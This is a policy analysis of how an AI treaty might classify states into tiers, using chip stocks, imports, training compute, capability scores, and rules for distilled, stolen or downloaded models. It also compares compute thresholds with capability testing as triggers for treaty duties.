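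A treaty's administrators would need to know whether a state depends on foreign teacher models, because a state that does would fall behind if it lost access to them, while a state with strong developers of its own would not. American companies can block suspicious accounts, and the agencies also advise them to alter their models' answers subtly to make them less useful for distillation. In April, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions on companies that distil American models, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains.

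None of this recovers answers that a developer has already saved. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant data from Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 came out 15 days after Anthropic began restoring access to Fable. If the agencies are right, the June suspension began too late or ended too early to prevent the copying.

Distillation can also produce specialised systems that no training threshold would flag. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for defence (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). *Chinese research details distillation for military use* (Jamestown Foundation) warns that such systems may lack the original models' safeguards.

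### Stolen weights

A state that steals a model gets all of it, and may get one that its developer never released. The state would then have no gap to make up. A model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on one portable drive, and an ordinary gigabit connection could transfer it in about three hours. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

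If a state stole a model, chip counts would be the only main indicator to reveal anything, and they would show that the state could run the model, not that it had stolen it. The state would be unlikely to submit the model for testing, and the owner might not know about the theft or might prefer to keep it quiet. The other parties would probably have to rely on intelligence services and whistleblowers.

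### Development or possession?

If possessing a dangerous model is enough to put a state in the upper tier, one open release could move almost every state there. Even a government that hadn't downloaded the model could do so at any time. Inspectors would have far more states to visit, and the tiers would no longer show where the danger was greatest. But if only domestic training counts, a state could use a downloaded model to attack its neighbours' computer networks and stay in the lower tier.

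The table applies both rules to four invented states. It also applies a third rule, which puts a state in the upper tier if it has a dangerous model and at least 10,000 H100-equivalents to run it on.

| State | Possession | Ability to develop | Ability to run at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a dangerous model itself and has 100,000 H100s | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| Downloaded one and has 50,000 H100s | Upper | Lower | Upper |
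| Distilled one and has 5,000 H100s | Upper | Disputed | Lower |
| Downloaded one and has 24 H100s | Upper | Lower | Lower |

**Ability to develop** is the right basis for classification if the main fear is that a state will build something more dangerous than any existing model. A state's classification then stays the same when a foreign model is released. But a model distilled from a foreign one can score well even if its developer could not have made it alone. Inspectors would have to find out how much of the training data came from foreign models, and the developer would have reason to hide this. The rule also doesn't cover the harm that existing models can do.

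**Ability to run at scale** covers attacks that need thousands of copies of a model. Once a dangerous model is available for download, every state has access to it, so the rule becomes a chip count. This prevents one release from reclassifying every state as advanced, but the chip threshold should fall whenever a more efficient open model appears. The rule also gives no protection against harms that need only a few copies, such as help with a biological weapon, which the state with 24 H100s could run.

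The remaining option is to put the duty on **the releasing state** and leave the downloaders' tiers unchanged. A state would have to test its developers' models before they published the weights, and block the release of any model that exceeded a capability trigger. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, since it bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring the weapons or helping other states make them. For now the duty would affect few governments, because the leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's May data came from Chinese and American developers.

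California's vetoed bill SB 1047 shows how such a duty could extend to modified copies. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, the bill treated a copy of a regulated model as a derivative, even if it was fine-tuned, as long as the fine-tuning took less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the fine-tuning exceeded that amount and cost more than $10 million, the result counted as a new model. A treaty could use a similar threshold to decide when responsibility passes from the state that released a model to the state that modified it, but the threshold would have to be far lower, since 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is more than it took to train GPT-4.

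Governments may not want this duty. The American voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. This is a good reason to allow most releases. But a government can end an unnecessary delay at any time and cannot undo a mistaken release, so the threshold for stopping a release should be fairly low.

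A duty on releasing states has no effect on models that are already public or that come from states outside the treaty. Distillation and theft need a different duty, because the state where the original model was developed did not agree to share it. The treaty could require that state to make its companies secure their weights, look for large-scale copying and report thefts to the other parties. It would still need a rule for the state that copied the model, which could otherwise gain a dangerous capability without taking on any duties.

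## Do the indicators put the same states in the same tier?

The table applies the four indicators to two leading states, five middle-ranking ones and Senegal, which has little computing capacity of its own. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

| State | Chip stock (H100-equivalents, early 2026) | Recent chip imports (H100-equivalents) | Largest known training run (FLOP) | Best own model (ECI) |
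|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12–15 million | About 8.6 million in 2025 | At least 5 × 10²⁶ (2025) | 174 (November 2026) |
| China | 1.7–3 million | About 40,000 under US licences since December 2025 | Above 10²⁵ (mid-2025) | About 165–170 (inferred) |
| United Arab Emirates | – | Up to 88,000 authorised for one company (November 2025) | At least 3.8 × 10²⁴ (2023) | – |
| France | Under 1 million (whole EU) | – | About 2 × 10²⁵ (2024) | – |
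| United Kingdom | – | – | Above 10²⁵, but only with Google DeepMind | 154 with Google DeepMind, 117 without (December 2025) |
| Singapore | – | Under 87,000 (year to January 2025) | – | – |
| India | – | – | – | – |
| Senegal | – | – | – | – |

### Where the figures come from

Each state's stock figure is a world total multiplied by that state's share. *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, while *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, 2026) puts it at about 20 million. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. A chart by the bank MUFG in *The AI Weekly* (2026), based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, gives the United States 75%, China 15%, the EU under 5% and everyone else 5%.

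The difference between a 10% and a 15% share for China amounts to up to a million H100-equivalents. Lists of known computing clusters cannot resolve this difference, because the Federal Reserve (2026) treats their Chinese figures as lower bounds. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US has over 70% of the world's AI compute and is widening its lead over China"; 何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Together with the 10% share of performance, this means that the average AI chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

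The American import figure is also derived. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If it reached 17.1 million at the end of 2025, it was about 5.2 million a year earlier, so the world added 11.9 million. A 72% share of that is 8.6 million, and nearly all of it counts as imports because Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips.

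The only firm number for the Emirates comes from an export authorisation. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports to the Emirati company G42 equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 88,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits. Singapore's figure is an upper limit of 87,000 H100s. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was $130.5 billion, and less than 2% of its shipments by value went to Singapore, which would buy fewer than 87,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

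Training compute is better documented by model than by state. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the American model Grok 4 and 2 × 10²⁵ for France's Mistral Large 2. The Emirati figure comes from applying the 6*ND* formula to Falcon-180B, which was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. For China, the last reliable public figure comes from the mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's model database, but these totals don't show how much compute each country's largest model used.

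Five of the eight states have no stock figure. Governments publish details of their own machines, such as Britain's Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 H100-class chips, but companies own most chips. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions but gives no national totals, because public sources rarely disclose a complete inventory or how fully the hardware is used. For Singapore, it lists budgets, such as S$270 million for the national supercomputing centre, but no chip count.

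Some published rankings fill these cells with poor figures. Voronoi (2025) lists the Emirates as having more than 23 million H100-equivalents, which exceeds both estimates of the world total. It also gives the country about 188,000 chips, so each chip would have to be as fast as 120 H100s. The ranking may include planned sites, but the 5 GW of Emirati projects that Europe 2031 lists would hold only about 6 million H100-equivalents if they had as much compute per gigawatt as Colossus 2.

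### How far behind is China?

Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, citing a 2026 analysis by Emberson. Prabhakar and colleagues collected assessments from mid-2026 that range from three to eight months, so seven is still possible but now near the top of the range. The best American score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by 14 points a year, so a lag of three to eight months corresponds to 3.5 to 9 points. This gives the table's range of 165–170 for China.

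The gap is much larger when measured in chips. The United States has five to seven times China's stock, and China would need 16 to 20 months to reach the present American level if its stock grew 3.3-fold a year. A treaty that set its trigger at a fixed share of the leading state's value could easily put the two states in different tiers by chips but in the same tier by models.

The short lead in models also means an annual review would sometimes move both states up at the same meeting. If the United States crosses a capability trigger at a random point in the year and China follows seven months later, the chance that both crossings fall between the same two reviews is 1 − 7/12, or 42%. With a three-month lead, it is 75%.

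### Four illustrative lines

The following lines are illustrative only, and nothing in the evidence singles them out as the right ones:

- **Stock:** 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of the world total in early 2026
- **Imports:** 50,000 H100-equivalents a year
- **Largest training run:** 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold
- **Score:** an ECI of 150, the level of GPT-5

Dividing and multiplying the first three lines by three shows how much the results depend on exactly where the lines are set. The ECI line can't be scaled this way because the index's zero point is arbitrary. But world computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, so it triples in about 11 months, and the best ECI score rises by about 13 points in that time. The ECI line therefore moves by 13 points each way, to 137 and 163.

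| State | Stock | Imports | Largest run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Upper at all three lines | Upper at all three | Upper at all three | Upper at all three |
| China | Upper at all three | Lower, but upper at the lowest line | Upper, but unclear at the highest | Upper at all three |
| United Arab Emirates | Unknown | Upper if G42 used its full allowance in a year, but lower at the highest line | Lower, but upper at the lowest | Unknown |
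| France | Unknown | Unknown | Upper, but lower at the highest | Unknown |
| United Kingdom | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on Google DeepMind | Depends on Google DeepMind |
| Singapore | Unknown | Depends on the address used | Lower, but unclear at the lowest | Unknown |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | Lower, but unclear at the lowest | Unknown |
| Senegal | Lower at all three | Lower at all three | Lower at all three | Lower at all three |

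Only ten of the 32 cells hold at all three lines, and all ten belong to the United States, China or Senegal. Senegal's are inferred from the absence of any known large site or model. A stock of 200,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to overlook there, because it would draw at least 170 MW, roughly a sixth of the country's peak electricity demand. China's inferred score is only 2 to 7 points above the highest score line of 163, and the uncertainty in scores for individual Chinese models can be larger than that.

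Licensed imports put China in a different tier from every other indicator. The Emirates might be in the upper tier by imports but are in the lower one by training runs. France is in the upper tier because of one model, which is at roughly twice the threshold. Saudi Arabia, which is not in the table, would also be in the upper tier because of a model that Epoch AI estimates is only 10% above the threshold.

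Countries' shares of the compute stock at least limit how many states could be in the upper tier. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and the United States and China have 82% of them, everyone else has 3.6 million, so no more than 18 other states can have 200,000 each. Tripling that line lowers the limit to six, and dividing it by three raises the limit to 54. Including the United States and China, the upper tier could therefore have at most eight members or as many as 56, depending on the line.

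These counts will also soon be out of date. At 3.3-fold growth a year, leaving a line unchanged for 11 months has the same effect as dividing it by three. Growth may also make some of the unknown cells easy to fill. One gigawatt at Colossus 2's density holds about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, twice the highest of the three stock lines. Europe 2031 lists 5 GW of announced projects in India as well as in the Emirates. Announced projects often shrink or run late, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the Emirates with the United States as the most competitive places to build, largely because data centres there can get power quickly.

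### Why the same state lands in different tiers

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule that assigns chips and models to states. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found the same problem across the whole AI supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in it, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. The report adds that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its activity is enough alone to show that a government is in control.

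Malaysia is the clearest case of a state that hosts foreign-owned chips, although it is not in the table. Large data centres there have become a key source of Nvidia computing capacity for leading Chinese AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Those chips could put Malaysia in the upper tier if they are counted by location, but most of them might count towards China's total if they are counted by use.

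China's own tier does not depend on this choice. Its stock by location is about 2 million H100-equivalents if the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about a third of it. Counting by use adds the roughly 1 million chips that Chinese companies reportedly rent abroad, for a total of 3 million. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not already include these, because it covers only chips that physically entered the country. Excluding both smuggled and rented chips leaves 1.3 million. All three totals are more than double the highest stock line.

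One state's chips can also run another state's models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American computing infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to Singapore, a trading hub. That equals about 780,000 H100s at $30,000 each, at least nine times what Nvidia shipped there. Singapore would therefore be far above even the highest import line if imports were counted by billing address, but below it if they were counted by shipping address.

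Broader trade data have the same weakness. In 2023 the largest gross importers of processor chips, a category that includes far more than AI chips, were Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and South Korea, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026). Much of what they import is re-exported. Hong Kong alone accounts for 11% of the world's exports of AI-related goods, according to the trade insurer Allianz Trade, cited in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

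Such a ranking puts the United States far too low. The country reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, 3% of the world total, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), although it uses about a quarter of the world's chips. Many chips enter the country inside finished products, so a trigger that counted loose chips but not servers could miss the state with most of the world's AI capacity.

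China's import tier could also depend on whether the treaty treats Hong Kong and the mainland as one state. Customs statistics treat them separately. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland. If the treaty combined the two, China's imports would be at least 15 times the 40,000 licensed H200s that Grunewald estimates have reached the mainland, and well above all three lines. But some chips in Hong Kong may be bound for other countries. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese resellers that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong warehouses.

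An import trigger can also lower a state's tier while the state keeps all its chips. In November 2026 Nvidia halted shipments to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). If the halt lasted a year, an annual import trigger would move every state in the region to the lower tier.

**A chip producer with few imports.** Huawei's output in 2026 is expected to be less than 4% of Nvidia's. That could still be up to about 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than 20 times the licensed H200s, if world capacity grows 3.3-fold this year and Nvidia supplies 60% of the increase. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory, which would make imports a better guide to China's compute than they are now.

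**A developer that trains abroad.** The Emirati developer of Falcon-180B trained it on rented Amazon servers. Under a territorial rule, the run would count for whichever state hosted those servers, and the Emirates would lose the run that puts them above the lowest line. The developer's nationality matters even more for Britain, whose tier on two indicators depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as British.

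Senegal uses open models and has no known model of its own near any of the three score lines. But the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the closed frontier in May, and they would score about 166 in November if the gap stayed the same. Under a possession rule, running one of them on a few servers would therefore put Senegal in the upper tier at all three lines.

Counting by the operator's nationality could also reclassify Senegal's small stock. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese data-centre operators concentrated in a few countries, including Senegal, Ghana and Zambia. In eight countries, Chinese companies accounted for all the investment linked to a known American or Chinese operator, while American companies did so in 26. Counting this way would move much of these states' capacity to the United States and China, whose totals are already the largest, so neither country's tier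 would change.

### Who would be wrongly included or left out?

Whether a state is in the wrong tier depends on which harm the treaty is meant to prevent. Suppose the treaty is meant to identify states that could train a model close to the frontier, and only the United States and China can. At the middle lines, using licensed imports would leave out China. This is the worst error in the comparison because it exempts one of the two states the treaty most needs to cover. Using training runs would include both states but would also wrongly include France, Saudi Arabia and perhaps Britain. Using the stock would include both as well, along with between 0 and 18 states that don't belong.

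If the treaty is mainly about running thousands of copies of existing models, a state that hosts 200,000 H100-equivalents might belong in the upper tier whoever owns them, provided its government could take them over. A training-run threshold would then wrongly put France in the upper tier if France had completed one large training run but had few chips, and it would leave out a host that had never trained a large model. Public data can't show how many such hosts there are.

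The most important missing data are therefore the number of AI chips in each middle-ranking state and the nationality of the companies using them. These would fill most of the stock column and settle the dispute over rented chips. Some host governments don't have this information themselves. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the names of chip customers in his country, saying his officials were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026).

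The next most important figure is the size of China's largest training runs since mid-2025, which would show whether China stays in the upper tier when the training line is tripled. Only the developers can supply it reliably, but published details sometimes allow a check. For example, DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same peak speed. At full 16-bit speed, those chips would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The model's size and training data give an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a plausible 33% utilisation.

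The easiest gap to close would be the lack of comparable scores for French, Emirati, Indian and Singaporean models. Developers in all four countries have published model weights, so a treaty body could run the same tests on the released models without anyone's permission.

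## Should compute decide the tier or only start an inquiry?

Once inspectors establish that a state's largest training run crossed the trigger, a treaty could move the state to the upper tier at once, or it could call for tests of the state's models and base the tier on the results. Most researchers who have debated this choice were writing about laws for models, and some of their arguments are weaker when applied to a treaty that classifies states.

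### Compute as the deciding measure

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that compute should be the main trigger because nobody knows all the ways advanced AI could fail. Aviation regulators can calculate risks from a long record of accidents, but AI has no such record. A test for dangerous capabilities can find only the dangers its designers thought of.

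Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities if anyone could predict them. They want to act before training starts because, once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control its use, which takes more invasive checks. Their draft still leaves room for judgement. Its technical body can pause a monitored run that shows worrying capabilities and exempt activities it considers safe, such as training for self-driving cars, even above the compute limit.

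The argument about unknown dangers applies equally to states, since no set of tests can prove that a state is harmless. The argument about timing depends on what the upper tier requires. A ban on large training runs has to apply before a run starts, but a duty to report incidents could start a few weeks after the run without losing much.

### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. If each correlation were 0.8 and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

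Heim and Koessler want to use compute to select models for notification and testing, and the test results to inform which safeguards a developer needs. They argue that cruder measures should generally trigger lighter and less final duties. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. They make an exception for thresholds so high that only a few well-resourced companies are affected.

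*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a filter, but notes that the follow-up tests have no standard method and give a result only after the developer has paid for training. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

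*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for light duties in particular. Registering a system is a small burden for a developer and lets the government see what companies are building. Compute and cost may also be the only workable measures until governments can test models well.

A compute filter followed by a capability test works best when a regulator can fine a company or keep its product off the market. A treaty body has no such power over a government. A state above the compute trigger would also take the test to show that its models are harmless, which is what tests do worst. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is difficult to prove a model lacks a capability.

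### Compute as too poor a proxy

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason is that good small models outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon-180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. The difference in training compute is smaller because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* formula, that took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10²⁴. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would still have covered only Falcon-180B, the weaker model.

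Such cases matter less for states than for models. Meta also trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the United States would have been above the threshold anyway. The problem remains for a state with efficient developers but no very large training run, as Canada may have been. Hooker's examples of small models that beat Falcon include Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, and in mid-2025 Epoch AI identified no Canadian developer as probably having used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

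Hooker also argues that fixed thresholds suit quantities whose distribution hardly changes, such as birth weight, but that the relationship between compute and performance changes too fast for one. Hooker would instead rank models by an index of several measures, which could include compute, and examine the top 5% to 10% each year. Applied to the 193 members of the United Nations, that rule would put 10 to 19 states in the upper tier every year, regardless of how many were dangerous.

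Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds, since a crude measure can still be a useful filter. This answers the objection about false alarms, because a second step can correct them, but not Hooker's prediction that a growing number of risky models will stay below the threshold as small models improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the same problem for treaties.

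### What is a test worth to a rival?

All three camps can agree that capability is a better indicator of risk than compute, but harder to verify. For a treaty, they disagree mainly about whether rival states gain more from an accurate measure they cannot check or a less accurate one they can. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Neither would accept the other's test results on trust.

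Suppose a test recognises 95% of dangerous states if they take it honestly and none if they rig it, while compute flags 80% of them. If a rival thinks the chance of rigging is *r*, it expects the test to catch 0.95 × (1 − *r*) of dangerous states. The test is then better than compute only if *r* is below

1 − 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 16%

Allies might trust each other that much, but the United States and China probably would not. Better access would help, because tests that foreign inspectors ran would be harder for a state to rig. The 80% is not guaranteed either, since it would fall if states could hide large training runs.

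### A state that refuses the test

Suppose the trigger is 10²⁵ FLOP and a state declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It says the model works for its intelligence service and refuses to let foreigners test it. The treaty then needs a default rule for classifying the state without a test.

If the state stays in the lower tier until a test shows danger, every state with something to hide will refuse testing. If it instead moves to the upper tier until a test clears it, compute decides the tier of every state that refuses, and the first two positions differ only in how they treat states that agree to testing.

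A refusal to be tested is stronger evidence of a dangerous model when fewer harmless states refuse. Suppose half of the states above the trigger have a dangerous model, and 80% of those refuse testing. If only 20% of the harmless states refuse, 80% of all refusers are dangerous. If 60% of the harmless states refuse because the test would expose military secrets, that share falls to 57%. A less intrusive test would therefore make refusals more informative.

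Under the EU's AI Act, the presumption of systemic risk stands unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise with evidence. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is stricter. It lets inspectors block a monitored run if they do not get enough access to the data, and it treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers and governments to err on the side of safety when data are limited. That favours the upper tier as the default. But a harmless state with real secrets would then carry duties it does not deserve, and a rival might press for tests to learn those secrets. A treaty could reduce these problems by applying the duties in stages. Reporting and chip inspections would start at once, and limits on training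 only if the state still refused the tests after, say, six months. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures of this kind if regulators can lift them later.

Someone must also be able to order an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state may vote. Scher and colleagues base their challenge inspections on that mechanism, but their council has to approve each one. That council normally takes active decisions by consensus. If inspections also required consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself.

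### An example with 20 states

Suppose four of 20 states are dangerous. Compute flags 75% of dangerous states and 25% of harmless ones. An honest test flags 90% of dangerous states and 25% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, and the example assumes that the two measures' errors are independent. The table gives averages, so some entries are fractions of a state.

| Rule | Dangerous states in the upper tier (of 4) | Dangerous states missed | Harmless states in the upper tier (of 16) |
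|---|---|---|---|
| Compute decides | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Compute, then an honest test | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Compute, then a test that half the dangerous states rig | 1.35 | 2.65 | 1 |
| Compute, then dangerous states refuse the test and stay in the lower tier | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Compute, then dangerous states refuse the test and move up | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| An honest test of all 20 states | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Either compute or an honest test is enough | 3.9 | 0.1 | 7 |

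If no state rigs the capability test, adding it to the compute indicator removes three false alarms but adds 0.3 misses. This is worthwhile only if a miss does less than ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If half the dangerous states can rig the test, that limit falls to about 1.8 times. The choice of default matters more than the quality of the test because it determines whether the treaty catches three of the four dangerous states or none.

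Even a perfect test could not catch more than three states, because the fourth is never tested. That state may have an unusually efficient developer, a model copied from abroad, or a hidden data centre. Ord adds that a state might use far more computation each time it runs a model from a small training run.

The two-step design allows a lower compute trigger, because the test can clear many of the extra states. Suppose the trigger fell far enough to flag all four dangerous states and ten harmless ones. After an honest test, the upper tier would contain on average 3.6 dangerous states and 2.5 harmless ones. That is more dangerous states and fewer harmless ones than if compute alone decided the tier at the original trigger. But inspectors would have to test 14 states instead of seven, and small training runs are harder to detect. Kumar and Manning warn that even a fixed threshold could strain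 regulators as the number of models above it grows.

Accepting either measure as sufficient misses the fewest states, but it requires testing every state and wrongly includes seven harmless ones. It may also miss more states than the independence assumption implies, because a state that can hide a training run may be good at rigging tests too. If the two failures coincided as often as these rates allow, the average number of misses would rise from 0.1 to 0.4.

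A cheaper option is to test unflagged states only when there is a specific reason for suspicion. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a similar power, which lets the European Commission designate a model based on its capabilities. A treaty could allow any party to request a test on the basis of intelligence, a whistleblower's report or a published model. This would work well for downloadable models such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can test, but testing a secret model would depend on somebody finding out that it exists.

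### The ICT4Peace proposal

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes a threshold that combines compute and capability. Binding international rules would apply only to systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that had also demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The rules would cover loss of human control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Most other matters would stay with national governments or voluntary cooperation. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would review the threshold on a fixed schedule.

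Stauffacher expects rivals to accept such rules more readily because the same obligations would apply to American, Chinese, European and open models. Stauffacher also argues that most states will reject binding rules unless the agreement gives them access to AI, for example through shared regional computing centres and help adapting open models.

The proposal classifies systems, but a treaty could apply the same threshold to states by placing a state in the upper tier when one of its developers had such a system. Requiring both compute and capability would have the same weakness as the two-step design. DeepSeek-R1, with an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would reach at most 1/25 of the compute threshold, however well it performed.

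The capability condition could also miss dangerous systems, because it compares each system with the previous state of the art. If an American model met the condition and a Chinese model matched it seven months later, the Chinese model would not be well beyond the state of the art, but it could be just as dangerous. A fixed score would avoid this problem. The proposal also leaves open who would test the models and what would happen if a state refused.

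Stauffacher's precedent is the list of global systemically important banks, which regulators created after the 2008 financial crisis. They score banks on their size, their links to other institutions, their complexity and how hard they would be to replace. The banking rules use judgement differently from the AI proposal. A bank that scores above the cutoff goes on the list, and supervisors can also add a bank that scores below it. An AI treaty that copied this could place a state in the upper tier on strong evidence of capability, even if its training runs were small. Bank supervisors can legally require banks to hand over the figures, but a treaty body would have that power only if governments granted it.
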